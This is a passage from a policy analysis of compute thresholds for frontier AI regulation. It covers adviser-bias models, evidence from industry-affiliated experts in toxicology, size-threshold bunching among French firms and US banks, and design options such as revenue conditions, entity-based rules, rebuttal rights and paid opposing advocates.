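| "Low" | 10^25 to 10^25.6 FLOP | 10^25.3, or about 2 × 10^25 |
| "High" | 10^25.6 to 10^27 FLOP | 10^26.3, or about 2 × 10^26 |

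If the best threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the adviser would like about 8 × 10^25. The threshold the regulator sets after hearing "high" is closer to that figure on a log scale than the one it sets after hearing "low", so the adviser says "high" and the threshold ends up at four times the best level. Because the adviser is biased toward higher thresholds, it says "low" for a narrower range of best thresholds, which makes that message more informative.

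A third message, such as "medium", would not be credible at b = 0.1. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives a general formula for the cutoffs. With three messages, the first cutoff is 1/3 − 4b, which is below zero at b = 0.1, so the lowest range cannot exist. A third message can be credible only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083.

Even this crude advice is useful. The regulator's expected loss, using a formula in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), is the sum of each range's length cubed, divided by 12:

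(0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

Without advice, the regulator would set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and its expected loss would be 1/12, or 0.083. Advice reduces its typical error in FLOP from a factor of about 3.8 to about 2.2. The adviser's lack of credibility leaves it worse off, with an expected loss of 0.041 instead of the 0.01 it would have if it could prove the truth. It would therefore benefit from a way to make its claims checkable.

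When b is 1/4 or more, the cutoff falls to zero or below, and the adviser can't credibly convey anything. A bias of 1/4 means the adviser wants a threshold about 3.2 times the best one. By this standard, the regulator should ignore unverifiable advice from someone known to want a threshold ten times the best one. Advice can also be uninformative when the bias is smaller, because if the regulator expects to learn nothing and ignores every message, the adviser has no reason to make its messages informative.

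The same logic applies to an adviser who wants a lower threshold. With b = −0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, and the regulator would set the threshold at about 5 × 10^25 after "low" and 5 × 10^26 after "high". This adviser's more informative message is "high".

### Where the assumptions fail

The result depends most on the assumption that nobody can check the adviser's claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts such models with a kind that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in 1981, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose a company can prove the value of t, and the regulator assumes that t is 0 if the company stays silent. A company with evidence for any higher threshold would then do better to show it, so the regulator would learn almost everything.

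This reasoning applies to claims about, for example, a particular model's training compute or the hours a company spent answering BIS's first survey. It works less well for predictions that a law will drive startups away. It also fails if the company may have no evidence to disclose, because its silence is then less suspicious. In the OECD survey, Schuett and colleagues found that respondents agreed most with the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

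The model also assumes that the adviser knows the best threshold, but companies have no reliable estimate of how likely their AI systems are to cause severe harm.

Another assumption is that the regulator knows the adviser's bias, which is doubtful for a company such as Anthropic. A regulator who expects all developers to want high thresholds would find McCandlish's disclosure especially credible, because it supported a lower threshold. A regulator who suspects Anthropic of trying to burden competitors would find it less credible, although McCandlish expected a 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

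The model has no penalty for misleading the regulator, but in practice a company that does so may lose the regulator's trust, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Regulators also hear from several advisers and can compare their claims. Laws combine a threshold with duties, penalties and exemptions, so a company might accept a low threshold in exchange for lighter duties. A model with a single number can't represent that trade-off.

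### Which explanations fit the evidence

The table compares the explanations with the surveys, comments and legislative disputes described so far.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | Companies object more to frequent, detailed reports | Trade associations asked for fewer reports, and lab staff supported incident reporting | Costs look small for frontier developers |
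| Trade secrets | Companies resist advance notice and scrutiny by competitors | Lab staff were less keen on advance notice, and trade associations wanted confidentiality | Lab staff were the most open to scrutiny by other labs |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large developers want strict, broad rules | Anthropic proposed 10^25 | Anthropic would exempt most startups, and three large developers opposed SB 1047 |
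| Moral and commercial alliances | Safety advocates and some companies support the same bill | Both supported SB 1047 | The theory doesn't predict a gap in surveys |
| Regulatory capture | Industry influence produces rules that harm the public interest | Legislators weakened several bills after companies objected | People disagree about what the public interest requires |
| Better technical knowledge | The best-informed employees differ most from outsiders | The private sector worried less about evaluations | Lab staff supported registering large training runs |
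| Selection into employers | Opinions differ before people take their jobs | Safety-minded lab staff supported many restrictions | No survey followed people between jobs |
| Non-industry interests | Outsiders favour duties that others pay for | Outsiders were keener on notification | No survey measured respondents' funding or career interests |

The desire to raise rivals' costs is a poor explanation for the survey gap. If it explained the gap, staff at frontier developers would be at least as keen on registering training runs as everyone else, but in 2023 they were less keen than academics. It may still explain why a particular company supports a particular bill.

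Compliance cost, trade secrets, selection and non-industry interests all predict that people in industry will support advance notice less than outsiders do. The surveys mostly report one average for each group, so their data can't separate these explanations. More than one could be true. For example, an engineer might join a startup because she dislikes regulation, then dislike it more after doing compliance paperwork.

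A survey could separate some of these explanations by asking about two versions of a notification rule, one that costs companies nothing and one that also keeps every report secret. The likely cause would be cost if the gap disappeared under the first version, and concern about disclosure if it disappeared only under the second. A gap that remained under both would suggest selection or a general distrust of regulators. To distinguish selection from self-interest, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they moved between companies and government.

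## Expert affiliation and size thresholds in other regulated fields

The surveys of AI experts are small and recent, but researchers have measured similar disagreements in older regulated fields. Since the 1980s, they have repeatedly found that health scientists who work in industry judge chemicals less dangerous than those in government or universities do. Other studies have found that when a costly requirement starts at a fixed company size, some French firms and US banks stay just below that size, or report that they do.

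### Occupational-health professionals

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration held two months of hearings on a proposed standard for regulating substances that cause cancer. In *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) suspected that the seemingly scientific arguments depended partly on who employed the people making them. To test this, Lynn interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who work to prevent illness caused by workplace hazards.

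One survey question was whether carcinogens have a safe dose, below which they do no harm. Among respondents, 80% of those in industry and most academics thought so, compared with 37% of those in government. In 1983, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found no conclusive biological evidence for either view.

This 43-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. About 40 people from industry and 40 from government answered another of Lynn's questions. With groups of that size, a 43-point gap has a z-value of about 4.3. The largest z-value in the OECD survey was about 3.6.

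Most industry respondents accepted regulation. Two-thirds wanted no change to the rules protecting workers from risks such as cancer, while 80% of government respondents wanted stricter rules and academics were evenly split. Among industry respondents, 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. The staff of frontier developers surveyed in 2023 were similar. They supported most safety practices but were less keen on some duties to the state.

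Academics and officials also differed from each other on several questions. The OECD survey could have hidden such differences because it combined all non-private respondents into one group.

### Toxicologists in three countries

*Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. Two later surveys repeated many of the questions. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) approached all 490 members of the Canadian society, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) approached all 857 members of the British one. Only about a third replied in each country.

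All three surveys asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain to cause cancer in humans. Lynn had asked a similar question in slightly different words. The table shows the percentage who agreed.

| Sample | Respondents | Industry | Academia | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health professionals (Lynn) | 136 | 27% | 52% | 69% |
| US toxicologists | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
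| Canadian toxicologists | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| British toxicologists | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

Industry respondents were the least likely to agree in every sample. The gaps between industry and academia in Canada and Britain are weak evidence by themselves, with z-values of only about 1.6 and 1.4. The consistent direction across samples is stronger evidence. Even so, about half of the US academics also disagreed with the statement, so a person's employer is a poor predictor of their answer.

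The surveys also asked whether animals' reactions to chemicals are generally a reliable guide to human reactions. On this question the industry gap disappeared in Canada and reversed in Britain, where 52% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of academics. In a shorter version of the US paper, Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic described the same pattern as an "affiliation bias", in which industry toxicologists trusted animal tests somewhat more than others did in general, but less when a test found cancer.

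In Britain, 86% of toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate human cancer risk because some effects occur only at high doses. This is a technical reason to doubt such findings, but academics knew it too, so it doesn't explain why the answers varied by employer.

The OECD's private-sector respondents resembled the industry toxicologists in one way, as they were less worried than others about the limitations of capability evaluations. None of the AI surveys described earlier included a question about whether people trust an evaluation less when it finds a dangerous capability. That question would test for bias better than one about evaluations in general.

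### Employer influence or selection

None of these studies could separate an employer's influence from selection into jobs. The gaps Lynn found remained after controlling for age, region, religion and father's education. But Lynn did not control for politics, and the industry respondents were more conservative. Among respondents who reported voting for Carter or Reagan in 1980, 31 of the 49 who believed in safe doses had chosen Reagan, compared with 8 of the 26 who doubted them.

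Conservative scientists may have been more likely to take jobs in industry, or working in industry may have made scientists more conservative. Controlling for politics would not fully solve the problem, because if a job changes someone's politics, the control removes part of the employer's influence from the estimate.

The toxicologists also did different work, with academics doing more research and those in industry more product testing. In Britain, women made up 38% of academic respondents and 23% of industry respondents, and were more likely than men to accept animal evidence of cancer. This probably explains only part of the 9.6-point gap between British industry and academia. Even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to agree, their larger share among academics would account for about 3 of those points. In both the Canadian and the British papers, Slovic and colleagues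 concluded that finding the causes would take research designed for the purpose.

### How researchers measure bunching

Companies' behaviour provides a different kind of evidence about what a rule costs them. If obeying it costs more than staying small, some companies will stay just below the size at which it starts. Economists call the resulting excess of firms *bunching*, and they measure it in three steps:

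1. They estimate how many firms there would be at each size without the rule, using sizes far from the line or data from before the rule existed.
2. They compare this with the actual numbers. Bunching appears as too many firms just below the line and too few just above it.
3. They work out the cost. A firm holds back only if the rule would cost it more than the profit it gives up, so the largest firm that holds back reveals roughly how expensive the rule is.

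### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report details of employment contracts to the government, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined tax records from 1995 to 2007 covering about 200,000 manufacturing firms, and found that the number of firms dropped sharply between 49 and 50 employees.

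Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β). On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. In France the line had a bulge just below 50 and a dip just above it, then continued at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues used the lower level to estimate the continuing cost per worker:

τ = T^(−(1 − θ)/(β − 1))

Here T is the number of larger firms as a fraction of what the original line predicts, θ describes how output grows with the workforce, and τ is the factor by which the rules raise labour costs. If β is 1.8, θ is 0.8 and there are 9% fewer larger firms than expected, then τ is 0.91^(−0.25), or about 1.024, equivalent to a 2.4% tax on labour. The published estimate of 2.3% depends on θ, which the main analysis took from earlier research.

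In this model, the rules hurt workers and, to a lesser extent, large firms. Small firms gain because they pay lower wages and have no new duties.

However, part of the bunching came from misreporting by employers, who declare their own size for tax purposes. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that the peak at 49 disappeared when they reconstructed firm size from individual workers' social-security records. They concluded that many employers manipulated the number they declared, which could help them avoid the labour rules and carried no substantial penalty.

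If so, the rules may have distorted firms' growth less than the tax data suggest. Garicano and colleagues also found a weaker jump in payroll data, but their cost estimate hardly changed because it relied mainly on how much lower the line was beyond 50 employees. IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a policy brief on the same research, still urges caution about cost estimates that assume firms fully comply.

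### US banks and the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, tied several duties to a bank's total assets. At $10 billion, banks came under supervision by a consumer-protection agency and faced a cap on debit-card fees. Banks that stayed above that level for four consecutive quarters also had to run annual stress tests (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, 2016). Stricter rules applied at $50 billion.

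*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found that the ratio of banks with $10 billion to $11 billion in assets to banks with $9 billion to $10 billion fell from 1.09 before the Act to 0.42 afterwards. A preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain the fall, because the paper's method detected no regulatory cost at either threshold before the Act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new duties began.

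The estimated cost was 0.41% of annual profits at the $10 billion threshold and another 0.11% at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets and profits of 1.6% of assets, the total is about $4.2 million a year.

Surveys of banks had produced much higher figures, from 1.8% to 9.9% of profits. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks exaggerated to win lighter rules. But the surveys may also have included costs that did not depend on crossing a size threshold, which bunching can't measure. Comparisons of banks' recorded expenses, by contrast, showed almost no extra cost, partly because some burdens are never recorded as expenses and banks that bunch below a threshold avoid those burdens altogether. The bank evidence is a reason to check companies' cost claims, such as those the trade associations made about the BIS rule, but it doesn't show that they are false.

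In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules, and higher thresholds, including $100 billion and $250 billion, later replaced the $50 billion threshold for large-bank regulation. The new framework phased in duties at several sizes instead of imposing them all at once. The estimated cost at $50 billion almost disappeared, and the cost at $10 billion roughly halved. Some bunching remained at $10 billion, where the cap on card fees still applied. Alvero and colleagues had only one year of data after the change, but Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, also found less bunching below $50 billion in data from 2016 to 2023.

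Bunching also appeared below an earlier threshold of $250 million in bank assets, where the requirements of a community-lending law increased. In a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022), researchers found significant bunching from 1996 to 2004 and none before the reform that created the threshold.

Asset size is also an imperfect measure of risk. ICLE (2026), a law-and-economics think tank, cites the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks as evidence. It adds that firms lobby to move or preserve a threshold once Congress has set it. Both problems also come up in disputes over compute thresholds.

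### What carries over to AI

AI developers calculate their own training compute, much as French employers declare their own size. The French evidence suggests that some developers will report a number that suits them if penalties are weak and nobody checks. Researchers detected the French misreporting because a second set of records existed. Outsiders have no second set of records for most closed models, although a cloud provider's records could fill that role for some.

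Costs also jump at the AI thresholds, as with the transparency reports that states require at 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model, but the model is only slightly weaker if the planned run was close to the threshold. Under the earlier scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP would raise the model's loss by only about 0.5%, while cutting it from 3 × 10^26 would raise the loss by about 5.6%. Bunching is therefore most likely among developers whose plans are already close to the threshold.

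Evidence of bunching would be an unusual number of models just below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but that isn't evidence of bunching, because efficient training could explain it and McCandlish said some of the models were well below the threshold.

### Where the comparison fails

There are too few AI models to measure bunching in this way. Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks, while Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP in July 2026. If developers bunched as strongly as banks did at $10 billion, about 70% of the models within 10% of the threshold would be below it. A researcher would need nearly 50 models in that range to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, and would also need far more accurate compute figures than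 outside estimates provide.

An AI developer also gives up less over time than a bank does by staying below a threshold. A bank that stays at $9.9 billion gives up growth every year, but a developer can stay at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and keep improving its models through better data and algorithms. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold a year, after two years the same compute would achieve what takes about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP today. Estimates based on banks or French firms could therefore understate how attractive it is for AI developers to avoid a threshold.

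A threshold set in bank assets also stays meaningful for much longer than one set in FLOP. With 3% annual inflation, a fixed $10 billion threshold takes about ten years to lose a quarter of its real value. At MIRI's estimated rate of efficiency gains, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a quarter in just over three months. Inflation gradually brings smaller banks under the rules, while better training methods allow more capable models to stay below a fixed compute threshold.

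## Designing rules when the best-informed experts have a stake

Industry advice leans towards lighter rules, but a rule-maker can't correct for this well by taking the midpoint between industry's view and everyone else's, or by ignoring industry altogether.

A regulator that splits the difference between companies and outside experts rewards exaggeration. Suppose companies want a threshold of 10^26.5 FLOP, outside experts want 10^25.5, and the regulator picks the midpoint of the two exponents. If everyone is honest, the result is 10^26. If the companies ask for 10^27.5 instead, the midpoint moves to 10^26.5, which is what they wanted. The outside experts can bring it back to 10^26 by asking for 10^24.5, but then neither side has given its real view. For some questions, such as how much compute was used to train a model, a midpoint makes no sense. If a company says 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a critic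 says 2 × 10^26, the regulator should ask for the training records.

Regulators who ignore industry lose facts that nobody else has. For example, McCandlish's disclosure about the compute used for Anthropic's 2026 models is directly relevant to whether a 10^26 threshold works. Even in the advice model described earlier, where nobody could check the biased adviser's claims, the regulator was better off listening.

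### Separating facts, predictions and values

The claim that a 10^25 threshold is too low combines several disagreements, and different people are qualified to settle each.

| Question | Type | What to ask an adviser for | Who should settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many developers have passed 10^25 FLOP? | Fact | Compute records | The regulator |
| How many hours does a report take? | Fact | Time records from companies that have filed one | The regulator |
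| How many models will pass 10^25 by 2028? | Prediction | A number, a date and a probability | The regulator, after comparing several forecasts |
| How many harmless models is it worth examining to catch a dangerous one? | Value | Reasons, and who would bear the cost | The legislature |

On factual questions, a company that holds the records can usually prove its claim easily. If it doesn't, the regulator can treat the claim as unproven without assuming it is false. BIS could reasonably have responded this way to the trade associations that disputed its estimate of 333 hours a year without offering their own. Some records are commercially sensitive, so the regulator also needs a confidential way to receive them.

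Predictions are more useful when someone can check them later. Sacks's warning that a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley has no date or number. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. A regulator could record such forecasts and give more weight to advisers who turn out to be right. But the top of each range is about three times the bottom, so even a careful forecast may not settle how many companies a rule will burden.

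A small calculation shows where values come in. Examining a model is worthwhile if

Δp × H > c

where c is the cost of the examination, Δp is how much it lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and H is how bad the catastrophe would be, in dollars. If an examination costs $2 million and the catastrophe would do $1 billion of damage, the examination has to lower the probability by at least 1 in 500. If the damage would be $10 billion, 1 in 5,000 is enough. Companies can document c. Nobody has a reliable estimate of Δp. H includes a judgement about what lives are worth, and an engineer at a frontier developer has no more authority on that than anyone else. An elected legislature can at least answer to voters for its choice.

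Factual questions can never be perectly separated from value judgments. In Lynn's survey, respondents' answers differed by employer even on the apparently factual question of safe doses for carcinogens. Where evidence is limited, a regulator should expect values to influence experts' factual answers, including those of experts outside industry.

### Compute as a trigger for scrutiny

A compute threshold is easier to agree on if crossing it leads only to further scrutiny. Heim and Koessler would use it mainly to let regulators see which models might be dangerous and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. They would also allow precautionary safeguards at the threshold, as long as a company could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Under this design, setting the threshold too low leads to some wasted reviews.

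*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, similarly concluded that compute works best as a cheap initial screen. Executive Order 14110 came close to this design, while the EU also attaches heavier duties to its threshold.

A compute threshold used as a filter misses capable models that stay below it. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities without crossing a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs.

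Specialised models can also fall below the threshold. Training ESM3, a protein model, took about 10^24 FLOP. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it, because the AI Act lets the Commission consider grounds other than compute. That makes the EU's threshold safer than one with no exceptions. But developers don't have to notify anyone about the compute used for models below the threshold, so the Commission has to learn about those models some other way.

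### Adding revenue or research spending

A revenue condition protects startups from the burden of a low compute threshold, and all three state laws use one for their heavier duties. *The California Report* was sceptical of general measures of developer size because a small company can build an influential model, as China's DeepSeek did, and a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Combining revenue with compute mostly solves the second problem, since a retailer that never trains a large model stays outside the rule, but it does not solve the first.

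Research spending is a better test than revenue for laboratories funded by investors, and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal used it as an alternative. But it is easier to manipulate, since a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and base coverage on features of the company, with no compute threshold. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with US financial regulation, where many duties depend on the institution because its products change quickly. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve one product at a time.

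They argue, in part, that training compute is becoming hard to define. If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training? If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, should the successor be covered too? A legislature could answer each question, but states might answer differently, and companies near the threshold would press for answers that exempted them.

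They also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, fail to screen employees for sabotage, or run hundreds of small models together as a powerful system. A duty on the company can cover all of these. It also avoids arguments about when an update creates a new model, because the developer would report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running, and separately on major decisions in between.

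Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. But courts and bank regulators already have tests for common control, and evasion would be conspicuous because few companies can plausibly claim to be at the frontier. The second, to which they concede they have no very good answer, is that a rule for the biggest spenders will miss cheap models if dangerous capabilities spread to them. Magic's coding model, which used about $4 million of compute, suggests that this may happen soon, although a good coding model isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

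### Four developers under five rules

The choice of scope has large effects even among a few companies. The table applies five rules to four invented developers. The FLOP figures are for each developer's largest model.

| Developer | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 and $500 million revenue | Above 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Above $1 billion in AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
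| Frontier lab: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $5 billion revenue, $4 billion research | Covered | Escapes | Covered | Escapes | Covered |
| Rich firm: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $20 billion revenue, $600 million research | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Escapes |
| Startup: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, $20 million revenue, $60 million research | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Low-revenue lab: 3 × 10^26 FLOP, $100 million revenue, $1.5 billion research | Covered | Covered | Escapes | Escapes | Covered |

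The 10^26 threshold with a revenue condition covers only the rich firm. The low-revenue lab has the largest model, and the frontier lab may have the most capable one if it trains efficiently, but both escape. (In the three states, the low-revenue lab would still have the lighter duties.)

If developers cared only about their own burden, this rule would also be the most popular of the first four. The frontier lab would accept either version of the 10^26 threshold, the low-revenue lab would accept either rule with a revenue condition, and the startup would accept anything except 10^25 alone. Investors in startups would agree with the startup. The rich firm is covered under all four, so it has no reason to prefer one unless it wants its competitors to bear the same costs, in which case it would favour 10^25 alone. A nonprofit whose main fear is missing a dangerous model would also favour that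 rule. A regulator with few staff might prefer 10^25 with the revenue condition, which exempts the two developers least able to pay for compliance.

These predictions assume that each party follows its self-interest, and they can be wrong. Anthropic most resembles the frontier lab, but it proposed a threshold of 10^25.

A rule for models above 10^25 FLOP from developers with either $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending would cover everyone except the startup. Anthropic's June proposal was similar but counted only AI-related revenue.

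All of this assumes that someone knows the FLOP figures. An estimate accurate to within 30%, as the EU requires, would leave all four developers on the correct side of both compute thresholds. An outsider's estimate that was wrong by a factor of four could put any of them on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Updating the threshold

The EU and California both provide for updates in different ways. The European Commission can itself change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers given by the AI Act, subject to objection by the European Parliament and the member states. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the figure.

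A regulator with the power to revise a threshold may not use it. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the EU threshold, but nine months later the Commission had not committed to a change. Requiring regulators to decide by a fixed deadline and publish their reasons would make delay harder.

The California Department of Technology must make its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. Besides outside verification, it has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and how simple the test is. But the department reviewed only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. Its form told people to leave out confidential information and warned that the state might publish responses under their names, which makes this kind of consultation a poor way to collect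 private information, though a good way to collect opinions.

Whether to raise or lower a threshold is also a choice of values. Under California's statute, the review should keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This favours a threshold that rises with the largest models over one that tracks a fixed level of capability.

A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest existing model so that it follows the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover about 15 models each year, and one within a factor of about three would cover about seven. These counts stay roughly stable, whereas the number above any fixed threshold keeps growing, so an agency could plan its staffing more easily. But a developer would need to know its competitors' compute to tell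 whether the rule applied. One company could also exempt others by training a much larger model. If the largest model took 10^27 FLOP, the tenfold rule would set the threshold at 10^26, and the frontier lab in the example would fall below it.

Others would define the frontier by performance. Maldonado wants Congress to direct a federal standards centre to develop a capability-based definition, in consultation with the private sector, and to update it regularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Both definitions would handle efficiency gains better than a FLOP count, but developers could not be sure before training whether a model would meet either one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous capabilities trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look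 for them.

A US agency would also need clear authority from Congress. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two developments that limit agencies' discretion. Courts have become less willing to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs explicit permission to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

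Updating thresholds has wide support. *The California Report* received more than 60 comments on its draft, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society, and many commenters stressed that thresholds must adapt. They disagreed about compute thresholds. Some called them necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. The published summary doesn't show which sector took which side.

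### A right to rebut the classification

Rules can let a company argue that a threshold has caught a harmless model, as they do in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, a provider can send its arguments with its notice that the model meets the threshold. If the Commission designated the model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months by giving new reasons.

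This puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. A company with a harmless model gains by showing that it is harmless, so the regulator learns something when a company doesn't try. This also makes a low threshold easier to accept, because the invented startup could argue that its model is far behind the best ones.

The right to rebut may be worth less to a startup than it looks. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, says the criteria are qualitative and give the Commission broad discretion to decide which models count as the most advanced. Showing that safeguards control the risk is not enough. A provider therefore has to pay for tests and lawyers and compare its model with rivals that it can't fully examine, all for an uncertain result. A large company can afford that more easily, so without a clear standard, the companies with the best lawyers could end up being the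 ones that get exemptions.

### Confidential notice to an independent body

If companies resist notification because they fear leaks or punishment, the government could have one body receive reports and another enforce the law. In US aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, under rules that offer some immunity to people who report.

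*The California Report* uses aviation as a model for reporting AI incidents, but warns that reporting systems work best for risks that both the reporter and the regulator want to reduce. In medicine, some evidence shows low compliance even where reporting is mandatory. An airline pilot and a regulator both want to prevent crashes, but a developer planning a large training run may not see any risk in it for the regulator to prevent.

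Separation can also delay a response, because a body with no enforcement powers that learns of a dangerous model might have to persuade another agency to act. IAPS wanted BIS to set clear criteria for which information to pass on and to whom, and the same approach would help here. The law could keep routine notices confidential and require the body to forward notices of a few specified emergencies at once.

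The surveys offer little guidance on whether companies would prefer this arrangement, because the OECD's examples of an "independent public body" included enforcement agencies.

### Accredited outside verification

Most current duties depend on what companies report about themselves. *The California Report* warns that when a company alone decides whether a law covers it, many may conclude that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI law in New York. Uuk reported that in November 2026, three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and evaluation results.

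Governments have few people to do this. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If between 103 and 306 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, a team of that size would have about three to nine models per person, though not every model will be on sale in the EU.

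Cloud providers could confirm some compute totals, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has tested how accurate and complete their reports would be if a customer tried to deceive them. If a developer owns its data centres, no cloud provider can confirm its totals.

Outside auditors could add capacity, as Illinois intends, but they might compete to be lenient. Critics saw this danger in Anthropic's leaked bill. Accreditation by a public body would set a minimum standard, but someone has to write that standard first. Commenters on *The California Report* described an immature field with no agreed standards, in which evaluators have poor access to the models they are supposed to examine.

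A self-regulatory organisation would take this further. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and a government agency would supervise it. The Cato Institute cites FINRA, the US securities industry's regulator, as a framework that can keep pace with an industry and use its expertise. Lawfare reported that the executive branch was considering such a body for AI, and named capture by industry as one of the main criticisms. The body would have excellent access to private information, but the companies with the greatest stake could end up making value judgements that belong to legislators.

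### Mixed panels and opposed advocates

The EU has put its technical experts and its interest groups in separate bodies. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most are academics, and all serve in a personal capacity, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. They can't work for an AI provider and must declare their interests. They can alert the Commission to dangerous models below the compute threshold. The Advisory Forum openly represents interests, including industry.

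This fits the distinction between facts and values fairly well, but each body has a weakness. Excluding current employees protects the Scientific Panel's independence but deprives it of recent inside knowledge, so the panel needs the power to obtain company records. The Forum's balance depends on how its members are classified. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, ECNL objects that only 36 of the 174 members represent nonprofit organisations, although the Act requires balanced representation. Disclosing interests helps officials interpret advice, but it doesn't supply the evidence a missing group would have brought.

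Another approach is to pay advisers to argue opposing sides instead of looking for neutral ones. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made the case for this in their 1999 paper "Advocates". Suppose a regulator will raise a threshold if it sees good evidence only for raising it, lower it if it sees good evidence only for lowering it, and otherwise leave it alone. Each search for evidence costs K and succeeds with probability x. The regulator can't observe effort, so it can reward advisers only according to the final decision.

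A single neutral investigator who searches one side changes the threshold with probability x. Searching both sides changes it with probability 2x(1 − x), because two successful searches cancel out. The second search therefore adds only x(1 − 2x) to the chance of a reward. To make it worthwhile, the reward has to be at least K / [x(1 − 2x)], and the expected payment is

2K(1 − x) / (1 − 2x)

If x is 0.3, this comes to 3.5K. If x is 0.5 or more, no reward will work, because an investigator who has found evidence on one side would rather not find any on the other.

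Using two advocates avoids this conflict. One is rewarded only if the threshold rises and the other only if it falls, so each has a reason to search for evidence. Suppose each search costs K and finds evidence with probability x. An advocate wins when their search finds evidence and the other's does not, which happens with probability x(1 − x). Each reward therefore has to be K / [x(1 − x)], which makes the expected total 2K, just enough to cover the two searches.

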